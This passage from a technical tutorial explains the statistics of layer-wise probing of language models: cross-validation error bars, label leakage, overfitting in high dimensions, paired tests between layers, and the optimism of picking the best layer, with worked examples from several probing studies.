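The average is always computed from the same 100 outcomes, so its standard error stays the same while the fold spread grows sevenfold. An error bar equal to the fold spread therefore shows how much accuracy varies on a single small test set. To get an error bar for the average, researchers often divide the fold spread by the square root of the number of folds. At layer 12 this gives 7.9/√5, or 3.5 points.

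That figure is very uncertain because five scores give only a rough estimate of a standard deviation. When the expected fold spread is 9.7 points, the measured spread will fall between about 3 and 16 points in 95% of runs. A shorter error bar at layer 12 than at layer 13 is therefore most likely due to chance. And dividing by √5 is correct only if the folds are independent, which they aren't.

### Why the folds are not independent

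Any two of the five probes share 60 of their 80 training statements. Each fold's statements also help train the other four probes. If the dataset happens to contain a few misleading statements, most of the probes learn from them, and their error rates rise together.

Bengio and Grandvalet, in *No Unbiased Estimator of the Variance of K-Fold Cross-Validation*, worked out what this does to the average. (Yoshua Bengio is also the Bengio who introduced layer-wise probes with Alain.) Let $e_i$ be 1 if the probe misclassifies example $i$ and 0 if it gets it right. With $n$ examples in $k$ folds of size $m$, the variance of the average of all the $e_i$, and so of the cross-validated accuracy, is

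$$\theta = \frac{1}{n}\sigma^2 + \frac{m-1}{n}\,\omega + \frac{n-m}{n}\,\gamma.$$

Here $\sigma^2$ is the variance of a single outcome, and $\omega$ is the covariance between the outcomes of two examples in the same fold. The same probe classifies both examples, so a poor training set makes errors more likely on both. For two examples in different folds, whose probes have overlapping training sets, the covariance is $\gamma$.

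In the running example, $n$ is 100 and $m$ is 20, so the variance is $0.01\sigma^2 + 0.19\omega + 0.80\gamma$. The covariances have far larger weights than $\sigma^2$ because there are so many pairs of examples. If the correlation between any two outcomes is just 0.01 instead of zero, the variance doubles and the standard error of the average rises from 4.3 points to 6.1.

The fold spread misses part of this. The variance of one fold's score is $(\sigma^2 + (m-1)\omega)/m$, and two folds have covariance $\gamma$. If scores move up and down together, their differences from one another don't show it, so the squared fold spread is on average only $(\sigma^2 + (m-1)\omega)/m - \gamma$. Dividing by $k$ gives the usual estimate of the variance of the average, whose expected value is

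$$\frac{1}{n}\sigma^2 + \frac{m-1}{n}\,\omega - \frac{\gamma}{k}.$$

Since $(n-m)/n$ equals $1 - 1/k$, this is too small by exactly $\gamma$. (If $\gamma$ is negative, it is too large.)

Bengio and Grandvalet prove that no formula can estimate $\gamma$ and add it back without bias for every data distribution. They first show that an unbiased estimator would have to be a weighted sum of three averages, each taken over products of two outcomes. If $\mu$ is the true error rate, the average of the squares $e_i^2$ has expected value $\sigma^2+\mu^2$, the average product within folds has $\omega+\mu^2$, and the average product between folds has $\gamma+\mu^2$. Matching the formula for $\theta$ requires weights of $1/n$, $(m-1)/n$ and $(n-m)/n$. These add up to 1, so the estimator's expected value is $\theta+\mu^2$ instead of $\theta$. Removing the $\mu^2$ would require weights that add up to 0.

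We can't subtract $\mu^2$ separately either, because our only estimate of $\mu$ is the average whose uncertainty we are trying to measure. A single run of cross-validation produces one such average, and one value isn't enough to show how much the average varies.

The theorem doesn't show how large the error is in practice. In simulations with ten folds, Bengio and Grandvalet found that $\gamma$ contributed a great deal to the variance when examples were few. When the data contained outliers, $\gamma$ contributed about as much as $\sigma^2$ even with 20 examples per fitted parameter. They used linear regression and measured squared error, so the contributions may differ in size for classifiers.

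### Simulations and brain scans

Varoquaux (2017), in *Cross-validation failure*, used simulations to measure the error in cross-validated accuracy directly. He wrote for neuroscientists, who train linear classifiers on brain scans and typically have about as many examples as many probing studies. He drew each simulated dataset from two overlapping clouds of points, placed so that a linear classifier would be right about 75% of the time. He ran cross-validation on each dataset, then tested the classifier on 10,000 new examples to measure the estimate's error. The table gives the 5th and 95th percentiles of that error over 1,000 repetitions, in percentage points. The figures in brackets are the bounds calculated from the standard error across folds.

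| Examples | Binomial bounds | Rule of thumb | Leave-one-out | 50 random splits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | −15 to +12 | ±15 | ±18.9 (±13.8) | ±15.3 (±3.4) |
| 100 | ±7 | ±10 | ±10.3 (±7.4) | ±8.1 (±2.0) |
| 300 | ±4 | ±6 | ±5.9 (±4.1) | ±4.1 (±1.1) |
| 1,000 | ±2 | ±3 | ±2.9 (±2.2) | ±2.1 (±0.6) |

Leave-one-out is cross-validation with as many folds as examples, so each probe is tested on one example. In the last column, each split holds out a random 20% of the examples. The binomial bounds assume independent outcomes, as does the calculation for the running example. The rule of thumb is Varoquaux's own summary of his results.

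With 100 examples, a measured accuracy of 75% has about a 5% chance of being more than 10 points too high, and the same chance of being more than 10 points too low. Bounds based on the standard error across folds are too narrow, at 0.73 times the correct width for leave-one-out and 0.26 times for the random splits. The random splits give the better estimate, but their test sets overlap, so the 50 scores are far more alike than 50 independent scores would be.

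Most of the error comes from having few test examples. Varoquaux repeated the experiment with a fixed, ideal classifier that was not trained on the data, and the errors were very similar. Training must still contribute some error, because a fixed classifier tested once on each of 100 examples has exactly the binomial bounds, ±7 points at 75% accuracy, while the trained classifiers had bounds of ±10.3. A correlation of 0.01 between test outcomes would explain the difference, since it would raise the standard error to 6.1 points, which corresponds to bounds of ±10.

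The brain scans gave similar results. Varoquaux and several colleagues had earlier split a range of datasets in half, run cross-validation on one half and checked the result on the other. The bounds were at least ±10 points. Real scans add a difficulty that the simulation lacked, because measurements from the same person or session resemble one another. Prompts written from a few templates also resemble one another, so ±10 points is a reasonable guess for the uncertainty with 100 such prompts, and may be too optimistic.

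With five folds, the fold spread is about as large as these bounds, so the error bars on many published profiles are roughly the right length by coincidence. With ten folds, they would be too long. Jalal-Kamali's study used 100 prompts. At a balanced accuracy of 0.85, typical of the later layers in that study, the binomial bounds are ±6 points, and Varoquaux's results suggest bounds closer to ±8.

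### More dimensions than training examples

The errors discussed so far are equally likely to raise or lower the measured accuracy. Other errors shift its average, and using more folds or repetitions doesn't remove them.

In the running example, each probe has 4,096 weights and an intercept, and learns from 80 statements. To fit any labelling perfectly, it is enough to solve

$$w \cdot h_i + c = y_i, \qquad i = 1,\dots,80,$$

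where $y_i$ is 1 for one label and −1 for the other. These are 80 equations in 4,097 unknowns. Unless some activations are identical or are exact combinations of others, there is a solution for every possible labelling, including a random one. In fact there are infinitely many, spread over 4,017 dimensions. They all agree on the training statements, and they can disagree completely about a new one.

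When several probes separate the training examples perfectly, regularisation affects which one is learned. The usual penalty adds $\lambda\lVert w\rVert^2$ to the loss, which favours small weights. When $\lambda$ is very large, $w$ points along the difference between the average activations of the two classes. When $\lambda$ is close to zero, the probe approaches the boundary with the widest gap between the classes. With no penalty, the loss has no minimum on separable data, because scaling up a $w$ that separates the classes always lowers the loss. The result then depends on when the software stops.

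Even a well-chosen penalty can't make up for missing data. Suppose the activations for true and false statements form round normal clusters whose centres are four standard deviations apart. The best linear probe would be 97.7% accurate. A probe that uses the difference between the class averages has to estimate that direction from $n$ examples, and every one of the $d$ dimensions adds some noise to the estimate. Its accuracy on new statements is approximately

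$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{4}{\sqrt{4 + d/n}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is again the cumulative normal distribution. For $d = 4{,}096$, this gives the following:

| Training examples | Accuracy on new statements |
|---|---|
| 80 | 70% |
| 300 | 83% |
| 1,000 | 92% |
| 10,000 | 97% |

The label is almost perfectly readable at this layer, yet a probe trained on 80 examples is right 70% of the time. The problem is usually less severe with real activations, because they vary much more in some directions than in others. But measured accuracy can still be 70% when a layer represents the property very clearly.

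The effect of the penalty also depends on the scale of the activations. If one layer's vectors are twice as long as another's but otherwise the same, weights half as large give the same predictions, and the penalty on them is only a quarter as large for the same $\lambda$. This is one reason to rescale the activations at each layer before fitting.

Researchers often try several penalties and keep the one with the highest cross-validated accuracy. That accuracy is then too high, because the choice depends partly on noise. To show how large this effect can be, Varoquaux took brain recordings of a person looking at faces and places and swapped the labels in every second session, so that no classifier should do better than 50%. He ran almost 50 standard combinations of classifier, smoothing and feature selection. With all 12 sessions, the scores ranged from 44% to 52%. With only four sessions,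 one combination reached 71%. The usual remedy is nested cross-validation, which sets the penalty by a second round of cross-validation within the training folds, so that the test fold plays no part in the choice.

### How noise can score zero

Leave-one-out cross-validation can badly misestimate a probe's accuracy when the classes are balanced, even though it seems like the best option for small datasets because each probe trains on all the examples but one.

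Suppose the activations for 50 true and 50 false statements contain no information about truth, and the penalty is strong enough to keep the probe's weights near zero. The probe can then learn only which label is more common in the training set. When the researcher holds out a true statement, 49 true and 50 false ones remain for training, so the probe gives every statement a 49/99 chance of being true and wrongly predicts "false" for the held-out one. When the held-out statement is false, the training set has 50 true and 49 false statements, and the probe wrongly predicts "true". After each of the 100 statements has been held out once, the measured accuracy is 0%.

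AUROC doesn't help if the researcher pools the predictions before calculating it. Each true statement scored 49/99 and each false one 50/99, so every false statement ranks above every true one, and the AUROC is also 0.

Five-fold cross-validation has a milder version of the problem if the researcher assigns statements to folds at random. A fold with 12 true and 8 false statements leaves 38 true and 42 false ones for training, so the probe predicts "false" throughout and scores 8 out of 20. Averaged over all random divisions of the 100 statements, the accuracy on pure noise is 42% rather than 50%. The running example avoids this because each fold contains ten true and ten false statements. The training set is therefore balanced too, and a constant prediction scores exactly 50%.

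### Related examples on both sides of a split

Even when the labels are balanced overall, they can be unbalanced among the training statements that share a word. Suppose ten statements mention India, five true and five false, and the training set gets all five true ones but only three false ones. A probe can then learn a slight association between India and truth, which pushes it toward the wrong answer on the two remaining statements, both false. The same effect produced 0% accuracy in leave-one-out, but here it is limited to statements that contain one word.

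This appears to have happened in an informal experiment on LLaMA-2-13B. The researcher shuffled the model's weights to see how well probes would do without anything the model had learned. There were two datasets, one of 1,500 statements about cities and one of 1,500 negated statements. Probes trained on a random 80% of each dataset and tested on the rest sometimes scored below 50%. A reader objected that a sensible probe should do no worse than guessing on noise. The researcher traced the low scores to the split. When a fixed collection of statements is balanced, whatever is over-represented in the training set is under-represented in the test set, so the training and test sets aren't independent.

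The researcher then repeated the test on 10,000 generated texts, and accuracy no longer fell far below chance. This dataset was larger and didn't consist of statements and their negations, so the result doesn't show which difference mattered.

Negations can have a much stronger effect than a shared country name. Suppose the 100 statements in the running example are 50 claims, each in a plain and a negated version, and that the probe can distinguish the claims but cannot detect the word "not". The two versions of a claim have opposite labels. With balanced folds, a test statement's counterpart is in the training set 80% of the time, and the probe then assigns the counterpart's label, which is wrong. In the remaining 20% of cases it is right half the time, so its expected accuracy is 10%.

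If the negations are replaced with paraphrases, which have the same label as the original, the same kind of probe is right whenever it was trained on the counterpart, and it scores about 90%. It has not learned to detect truth in either case. Both accuracies return to 50% if grouped folds keep the two versions of each claim together. Every claim in the negation training set then appears once with each label, so recognising it doesn't help predict the label, while the paraphrase probe is tested only on claims it wasn't trained on.

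Inflated accuracy is the more dangerous error because a researcher will look for a mistake after a score of 10% but may accept a score of 90% as success. In *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, Wu and Wei (2026) study probes that monitor language models for harmful or dishonest content. They collected 27 public datasets and discarded one, a set of sycophancy questions made from a single template, because it had 53.6% label leakage between training and test data. In their own dataset of true and false statements, they keep all statements with the same relation on one side of the split, so a probe tested on "was born in" statements has never trained on a statement about anyone's birthplace.

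### How accuracy depends on the number of labels

Wu and Wei's main experiment shows how much a probe can improve with more labelled examples. They trained probes on between 32 and a million labels and tested them on 36,000 separate examples. The most detailed results are for the seven Qwen2.5 models, which range from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They report probe error, defined as 1 − AUROC, which is 0.5 at chance and 0 for a perfect probe.

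As the labels increase, the error falls from chance towards a floor that depends on the model. With $D$ labels, it is approximately

$$E(D) = E_{\text{floor}} + (0.5 - E_{\text{floor}})\,\frac{D_0^{\,g}}{D^{\,g} + D_0^{\,g}}.$$

When $D = D_0$, the fraction is one half, so $D_0$ is the number of labels at which the curve has fallen halfway from chance to the probe's floor. The exponent $g$ sets how abruptly the curve falls.

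For judging whether a statement is true, a probe that reads every layer at every token, with $g = 1$, reaches the half-way point at about 8,200 labels in the 0.5-billion-parameter model and 240 in the 72-billion one. An accuracy profile uses a probe on one layer at a time. Wu and Wei also tested a probe of this kind, a logistic regression on the last token of the prompt. It reaches the half-way point with far fewer labels, 1,788 in the smallest model and 15 in the largest, but with $g = 0.61$ its error falls more gradually after that. The last column applies Wu and Wei's formula to the 80 training statements of the running example.

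| Model size (billions of parameters) | Half-way point, all layers | Half-way point, one layer | Distance covered by the one-layer probe with 80 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 8,177 | 1,788 | 13% |
| 1.5 | 2,036 | 395 | 27% |
| 3 | 975 | 127 | 43% |
| 7 | 2,132 | 99 | 47% |
| 14 | 846 | 65 | 53% |
| 32 | 1,356 | 63 | 54% |
| 72 | 243 | 15 | 74% |

In a 7-billion-parameter model, a one-layer probe trained on 80 labels achieves less than half of the gain in accuracy it could get from more labels. It would need about 3,600 labels to achieve 90% of that gain. Low accuracy in a small study is therefore weak evidence that the layer doesn't represent truth in a readable form.

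The percentages are rough because the fitted curve for the one-layer probe typically misses the measured error by 0.025, and at worst by 0.092. The half-way point also varies between model families. At 8 billion parameters, the all-layer probe needs about 140 labels to reach it in Qwen3.5 and 1,200 in Qwen2.5. It varies even more between tasks. Within Qwen2.5, the fitted constant that sets the half-way point is 30 times smaller for recognising harmful requests than for judging truth. Wu and Wei deliberately made their datasets difficult, so a probe may do better with 80 labels on an easier one. On seven of 14 public datasets they compared, the all-layer probe reached an AUROC of at least 0.90 with 32 labels.

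The number of labels can also change which probe looks better, because a more flexible probe can use more information but needs more labels to learn how. In every Qwen2.5 model, the one-layer probe beats the all-layer probe when labels are few, by up to 0.28 AUROC. The all-layer probe moves ahead at about 10,000 labels in the three largest models and 32,000 in the others. Similarly, the last token does better than a learned weighted average over the last 64 tokens at 100 labels, but the learned average does better at 10,000 labels in all three models tested.

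### Remedies and their limits

Grouped folds are the most important precaution, because leakage can change the average accuracy by tens of percentage points. The groups are hard to choose. If each statement is kept in the same fold as its negation, a probe can still learn that a certain template usually produces false statements. Grouping by template prevents this, but a dataset of 100 statements might use only five templates, and then the average is taken over only five groups.

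Related examples also carry less information than the same number of unrelated ones. If the outcomes within groups of size $q$ have a correlation of $\rho$, then $n$ examples are worth about

$$\frac{n}{1+(q-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With groups of five and a correlation of 0.3, 100 statements are worth 45, and the standard error at 75% accuracy rises from 4.3 points to 6.4. Grouped folds don't cause this loss of precision. It was there all along, and ordinary folds hid it.

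Repeating the cross-validation with new random splits makes the result depend less on one arbitrary division. *Cross-validation*, an undated tutorial on Varoquaux's website, shows how little this can help. It runs three-fold cross-validation on ten reshuffles of 100 points in two overlapping clusters. Individual folds score between 59% and 81%, but the total classified correctly in each run varies only between 67 and 71. This agreement is misleading because every run uses the same 100 points. By the tutorial's calculation, 95% of the accuracies measured on new samples of 100 points would fall in a range 18 points wide. Bengio and Grandvalet likewise note, in discussing their theorem, that repeated splits of one dataset are not independent repetitions of the experiment and so can't reveal its variance.

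A bootstrap imitates new samples by drawing from the existing examples with replacement. The simple version records whether the probe got each example right, draws from these outcomes many times, and measures how much the average varies. If examples are related, it should draw whole groups. This is quick and gives a fair estimate of the error from having few test examples, but it leaves out the variation from training probes on different data, because the probes stay the same throughout. Retraining the probes on every new sample would include that variation. However, each sample contains copies of some examples, which must stay in the same fold so they don't leak between training and test data. Each sample also contains only about 63 of every 100 original statements, so the probes learn from less data and tend to do worse.

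A permutation test checks only whether the accuracy could be due to chance. The researcher runs the shuffled-label control many times and counts how often the shuffled accuracy is at least as high as the real one. In the tutorial's example, the real accuracy is 66.9% and a hundred shuffles give between 37.8% and 63.0%, so the p-value is 1/101, or about 0.01. The shuffles also show the procedure's true chance level. If leave-one-out scores far below 50% on noise, it will also score far below 50% on the shuffled data.

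The shuffled labels have to preserve the structure of the data. For statements and their negations, the researcher should swap the two labels within randomly chosen pairs, since an unrestricted shuffle would create pairs in which both statements are labeled true. Even when a small p-value shows that a layer with 75% measured accuracy is clearly above chance, its true accuracy could be anywhere between 65% and 85%.

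Collecting more examples is the only remedy that both narrows the bounds and brings the probe closer to its floor, but the bounds shrink slowly. Going from 100 examples to 1,000 narrows them from about ±10 points to ±3. Reaching ±2 points at 75% accuracy takes almost 1,300 independent examples, even under the binomial formula. Another thousand sentences from the same five templates count as fewer than a thousand independent examples. Writing new templates or adding new facts usually helps more than filling the old templates with more names.

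## Comparing layers and choosing the best one

With 100 statements, the measured accuracy at a single layer could easily be ten percentage points too high or too low. But a claim that accuracy rises or falls between two layers depends on the difference between their accuracies. Researchers can often measure this difference more precisely than either accuracy, because the probes at every layer train and test on the same statements.

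### Why shared noise cancels

After cross-validation in the running example, the researcher has a table with 100 rows, one per statement, and 33 columns, one per layer. Each cell records whether the probe at that layer classified the statement correctly. If the dataset happens to contain many hard statements, accuracy will be too low in every column, but the difference between two columns will hardly change.

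Suppose the accuracies at two layers have the same standard error $s$ and their errors have a correlation of $r$. The standard error of the difference is then

$$s\sqrt{2(1-r)}.$$

With $s$ at 4.3 points, the standard error of the difference between two layers' accuracies is 6.1 points if their errors are independent and 2.7 if the errors have a correlation of 0.8. If both probes are 75% accurate, a correlation of 0.8 means that exactly one of them is right on about 7 or 8 of the 100 statements, compared with about 37 if the errors are independent.

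Classifiers tested on the same folds often get their high and low scores on the same ones. In an example from the machine-learning library scikit-learn, one classifier's fold scores had correlations of 0.88, 0.78 and 0.35 with those of three others. That example compares different classifiers on the same data, not one kind of probe on different layers, so the correlation between layers has to be calculated from the probes' own fold scores.

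Readers often compare two layers by checking whether their error bars overlap. Raschka (2018), in *Algorithm Comparison*, likens this to a test that assumes two independent test sets, and recommends a paired test when both classifiers use the same test set. If each layer's accuracy has a standard error of 4.3 points, the 95% intervals stop overlapping only when the gap reaches 17 points. The gap needed for significance at the 5% level is 12 points in a test for independent test sets, and a little over 5 in a paired test with a correlation of 0.8.

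Correlated errors also make a profile look more precise than it is. Neighbouring layers differ by only one block's output, so their probes tend to misclassify the same statements. Suppose the correlation between neighbours is 0.95 and is multiplied by 0.95 for each further layer. The difference between neighbours then has a standard error of only 1.4 points, so the curve looks smooth. The whole curve could still be four points too high, and its shape would not show it. For layers ten apart, the correlation is 0.60 and the standard error of the difference is 3.9 points, so a hill ten layers wide and four points high may be noise. Because of this correlation, a dip across three neighbouring layers is weaker evidence than three independent measurements would be.

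### McNemar's test with 100 statements

McNemar's test, which dates from 1947, uses only the statements that exactly one of the two probes gets right. Let $b$ be the number that only the first layer's probe gets right, and $c$ the number that only the second's does. If the layers are equally good, each of these statements is as likely to favour one layer as the other, like a coin toss. The probability of a split at least as uneven as the observed one is

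$$p = \frac{2}{2^{\,b+c}}\sum_{k=0}^{\min(b,c)}\binom{b+c}{k}$$

when $b$ and $c$ differ. Statements that both probes get right, or both get wrong, don't affect it.

Suppose one layer scores 80 out of 100 and another 75. The clearest possible case is that the better layer gets five extra statements right and loses none. Then $p = 2/32 = 0.0625$, so the difference misses the usual 5% level. If the split is 6 to 1 instead, the gap is still five points and $p$ rises to 0.125. With 100 statements, a five-point gap can therefore never reach the 5% level. A six-point gap can, with $p = 2/64 = 0.031$, but only if all six disagreements favour the same layer. These are the smallest gaps that count for various numbers of disagreements:

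| Statements that only one probe gets right | Split needed | Gap in points | $p$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 6 to 0 | 6 | 0.031 |
| 12 | 10 to 2 | 8 | 0.039 |
| 20 | 15 to 5 | 10 | 0.041 |
| 30 | 21 to 9 | 12 | 0.043 |

Dietterich (1998), in *Approximate Statistical Tests for Comparing Supervised Classification Learning Algorithms*, gives an approximation that is easier to calculate by hand,

$$\frac{(|b-c|-1)^2}{b+c},$$

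which has to exceed 3.84. It gives the same verdict for every row of the table. The −1 matters when disagreements are few, since without it a split of 5 to 0 would score 5 and pass.

A dip at a single layer rarely passes such a test. In Leung's curve for negated sentiment, accuracy falls from 64% to 56% between layers 2 and 3, but this is a loss of only five of the 64 test prompts, which can't be significant even if all the disagreements point the same way. A dip that someone notices in a finished curve needs stronger evidence, because they have in effect already searched the whole curve for one. The running example has 32 pairs of neighbouring layers, so a simple correction divides the 5% level by 32. The probe at one layer then has to get at least 11 statements right that the probe at the other gets wrong, even if none go the other way.

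A climb from chance to near the ceiling is unlikely to be noise. In the imagined profile for the 100 statements, accuracy rises from 50% at layer 0 to 86% at layer 20. The evidence for a difference is weakest if the two probes never fail on the same statement, so that 50 disagreements favour layer 20 and 14 favour layer 0. Even then, $p$ is about 0.00001, and it stays below 0.01 after multiplication by 528, the number of pairs among 33 layers.

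### Tests for cross-validated accuracy

McNemar's test assumes one training set and one test set, with independent test examples. Cross-validation uses several overlapping training sets, and its outcomes are correlated. Dietterich points out that the test doesn't measure how the result would vary with a different training set, so it is reliable only when that variation is small. With 80 training statements and 4,096 weights, the variation may be large. Also, if six disagreements all come from one template, they are correlated and should count as closer to one observation than six.

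The alternative is to compare the two layers fold by fold. Suppose layer 16 scores 83% and layer 12 scores 75%, with differences of 15, 5, 10, 10 and 0 points on the five folds. The differences average 8 points, with a standard deviation of 5.7. Dividing by $\sqrt5$ gives a standard error of 2.5 points and $t = 3.1$. With only five folds, $t$ has to exceed 2.78 to be significant at the 5% level, so the difference is significant, with $p = 0.035$.

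That calculation treats the folds as independent. Nadeau and Bengio, in *Inference for the Generalization Error*, propose a correction for the overlap:

$$t = \frac{\bar d}{\sqrt{\left(\dfrac{1}{J}+\dfrac{n_2}{n_1}\right)\hat\sigma^2}}.$$

Here $\bar d$ is the average difference, $\hat\sigma^2$ the variance of the differences, $J$ the number of splits, and $n_1$ and $n_2$ the numbers of training and test examples in each split. In the example, $1/J$ is 0.20 and $n_2/n_1$ is 20/80, or 0.25. The factor multiplying the variance rises from 0.20 to 0.45, so the standard error is 1.5 times as large. This lowers $t$ to 2.1 and raises $p$ to about 0.10, so the difference is no longer statistically significant.

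The extra term relies on a guess about the correlation between the results of different splits, which is unknown. Nadeau and Bengio set it to $n_2/(n_1+n_2)$, the value it would have if each outcome depended only on the test example and the size of the training set. They derived this for repeated random splits, whose test sets overlap by that fraction on average. In five-fold cross-validation the test sets don't overlap, so the correction is probably too strong, though the shared training data still produce some correlation. Nadeau and Bengio warn that the estimate can be too large or too small.

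Their simulations support the correction for random splits. They drew 500 samples of 300 examples from a letter-recognition dataset and compared a decision tree with a nearest-neighbour classifier. The uncorrected test produced false positives far more often than its nominal rate of 10%, while the corrected test stayed close to that rate or slightly below it. Dietterich had earlier found that the uncorrected $t$ test on ten folds was best at detecting real differences, but its false-positive rate was somewhat too high.

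If layer 16's ten gains and two losses are spread over the folds as just described, McNemar's test gives $p = 0.039$. The three p-values range from 0.035 to about 0.10, so it is reasonable to conclude that the evidence for an eight-point rise is suggestive and that reporting only the smallest would overstate it.

Repeating the cross-validation helps little here too. scikit-learn's *Statistical comparison of models using grid search* applies the correction to ten repetitions of ten-fold cross-validation, or 100 splits. The factor is 1/100 + 1/9, or 0.121, so the corrected standard error is 3.5 times the uncorrected one. Nearly all of the factor comes from the second term, which stays the same when repetitions are added.

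### A late drop in Mistral-7B

For *Layer-Wise Category Structure in Large Language Models* (ICML 2026), Bouwens trained 128 probes on residual-stream activations from four chat models, using 215 prompts in 16 categories such as spatial navigation and logical reasoning. One difference between the models is that accuracy falls in the late layers of Mistral-7B, so Bouwens had to consider how large a drop must be before it counts.

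With 215 prompts, each prompt accounts for just under half a percentage point of accuracy. If the late layer's probe gets six prompts wrong that an earlier layer's probe gets right, and the reverse never happens, the drop is 2.8 points and passes McNemar's test. If exactly one of the two probes is right on 20 prompts, the earlier layer's probe has to be right on at least 15 of them, a drop of 4.7 points. With 40 such prompts, it has to be right on at least 27, a drop of 6.5 points. Prompts that both probes get wrong don't count, even if the probes choose different labels from the 16 available. A drop of ten points would therefore probably be real, but a drop of two points could not pass the test.

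These thresholds apply to two layers chosen beforehand. If someone first noticed the drop in the curve, it would be fairer to correct for the number of neighbouring pairs searched, which is 31 for 32 layers. With 20 disagreements, the corrected threshold is a split of 18 to 2, or 7.4 points. The drop should also remain when the activations are scaled differently, since Bouwens found that scaling matters a great deal for another result.

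Bouwens rescaled each dimension of the activations by default before finding the order in which the categories become readable. With raw activations, that order had a rank correlation of only 0.287 with the default order, and with each vector divided by its own length, the correlation was 0.101. The prompts and networks were the same in each case, so a claim that one category becomes readable two layers before another depends heavily on how the activations are scaled.

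Sixteen categories also give little power to compare orders between models. By Fisher's approximation, a correlation $\rho$ has to satisfy

$$\operatorname{artanh}(\rho) = \frac{1.96+0.84}{\sqrt{16-3}}$$

for a study to have an 80% chance of detecting it at the 5% level. This gives $\rho \approx 0.65$, the figure that Bouwens reports. Any correlation below about 0.5 would usually fail to reach significance. Bouwens therefore sorts the layers into early, middle and late phases and avoids exact rankings, which suits a dataset with about 13 prompts per category. In a single category of that size, one prompt moves accuracy by almost eight points.

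### How much of the peak is luck

Researchers often report the layer with the highest probe accuracy, along with that accuracy. Even if each layer's estimate is unbiased, the highest estimate is too high on average, because a layer is more likely to rank first when chance has raised its estimate. This excess is called selection optimism.

Suppose all 33 layers have a true accuracy of 75%, and each measurement has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 4.3 points. The highest of 33 such errors averages 2.08 standard deviations, or about 9 points. The highest measured accuracy will therefore be about 84% on average, and every layer is equally likely to produce it.

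Correlation between the layers reduces the excess. If every pair of layers has a correlation of $r$, one can divide each error into a part that all layers share and a part of its own. The shared part moves the whole curve and doesn't affect which layer wins. Only the remaining part, with a standard deviation of $s\sqrt{1-r}$, contributes to the optimism, which is therefore

$$m_L\, s\sqrt{1-r},$$

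where $m_L$ is the average maximum of $L$ independent standard normal values. With a correlation of 0.8, the peak is about 4 points too high.

| Examples | Standard error at 75% | Optimism, independent errors | Optimism, correlation 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.3 | 9.0 | 4.0 |
| 1,000 | 1.4 | 2.8 | 1.3 |
| 10,000 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.4 |

Real profiles usually have fewer layers that could plausibly be selected, because many are clearly worse than the best ones. If only five layers are equally good and the rest are far behind, $m_L$ is 1.16, and the optimism with 100 examples and a correlation of 0.8 falls to 2.3 points. If one layer is far ahead of all the others, the optimism is close to zero.

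Selection optimism also grows with the number of layers: $m_L$ is 1.79 for 17 layers and 2.43 for 81. With 100 examples and a correlation of 0.8, the deeper model's peak would be inflated by about 1.2 points more than the shallower model's. In a plot of peak accuracy against model size, this could look like a benefit of scale, since larger models tend to have more layers.

In *Character Information in Language Models*, Acharya, Rimal and colleagues (2026) probed 16 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters for properties of words such as the last letter. In preliminary runs they took the best of every fourth layer, which gave deeper models more chances at a high score. For the final analysis they probed 12 evenly spaced layers in every model and measured how much choosing the best layer inflated the score. Averaged over models, the peak score was 0.001 to 0.019 higher than an estimate that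 corrects for selection, depending on the task. The gap did not grow consistently with depth.

Those figures agree well with the formula. Each task had about 800 examples, which gives a standard error of 1.5 points at 75% accuracy. For 12 equally good layers, the predicted optimism is 2.5 points if their errors are independent and 1.1 points if the errors have a correlation of 0.8. The measured optimism ranged from 0.1 to 1.9 points. The small values that Acharya and colleagues found don't show that selection is harmless in a study with 100 prompts and 33 layers.

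### Choosing the layer on other examples

Acharya and colleagues compared the peak with an estimate from held-out layer selection, which uses different examples to choose the layer and to score it. They used three folds and put all examples with the same word in the same fold. With the five folds of the running example, the researcher would score fold 1 by averaging each layer's accuracy over folds 2 to 5, picking the layer with the highest average, and recording only that layer's accuracy on fold 1. The researcher would then repeat this for the other four folds and average the five recorded accuracies. The chosen layer may differ between folds, so the result is the accuracy of a procedure that includes choosing the layer, not of any single layer.

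Acharya and colleagues acknowledge that the separation is incomplete, because the accuracy on fold 2, which helps choose the layer for fold 1, comes from a probe trained partly on fold 1. Full separation requires nested cross-validation, with the layer chosen entirely within the training folds. Held-out selection also has less data to choose with, so it sometimes picks a slightly worse layer. The gap between the peak and the held-out estimate therefore includes some real loss of accuracy as well as optimism.

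Choosing one best layer per model can also mean comparing different effects. Acharya and colleagues asked models questions such as what the last letter of "cat" is, and probed the final token of the prompt. Accuracy rose briefly at about 10% of the depth, by a similar amount in models of every size. It rose again in the second half of the network, much further in larger models. The best layer may therefore belong to the early rise in small models and to the late rise in large ones. When they analysed the first quarter and the second half separately, the effect of asking the question grew with model size only in the second half. Comparing fixed ranges of layers avoids the search for a maximum and makes it clearer what is being compared.

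The late rise seemed to start earlier in larger models, but this pattern was significant in only one of four tests, and with 12 layers, the start can be located only to within about 8% of the depth. The researchers therefore did not treat the pattern as a finding.

An earlier version of their experiment shows that leakage can create a peak. With a pool of only about 100 words and random folds, a probe for the most frequent letter peaked at 100% accuracy at layer 2 of Qwen3-8B because it had memorised the words. When the test words were new, accuracy fell to 35.8%, little better than the 30.9% from always guessing the most common letter. With a pool of 6,000 words, accuracy on new words rose to 84.5%, but the number of examples and the layers probed also changed, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the pool. Held-out layer selection would not have helped with the original design,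 because layer 2 would have scored highest on every fold.

Choosing the layer on a separate set of examples is simpler than nested cross-validation. Bonás, Almeida and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM*, add a direction to a model's activations to change how often it proposes harmful actions with software tools. They fit the probes on 35 scenarios, choose the layer on 16 others, set the strength of the intervention on 17 more, and measure its effect on a final 40. The choice of layer can't inflate the final result because the four sets are separate, and translations and repeated responses stay in the same set as the original scenario.

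The selected layer can still be a poor choice. For one of the models, the 16 scenarios produced only two harmful responses, both from closely related requests, and Bonás and colleagues warn that this makes the selection unreliable. They choose the layer by balanced accuracy, half of which comes from those two responses, so classifying one more of them correctly raises a layer's score by 25 points. A layer picked this way may work well enough for an intervention, but it would be weak evidence about where the model represents harmful intentions.

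### Peaks that are hard to locate

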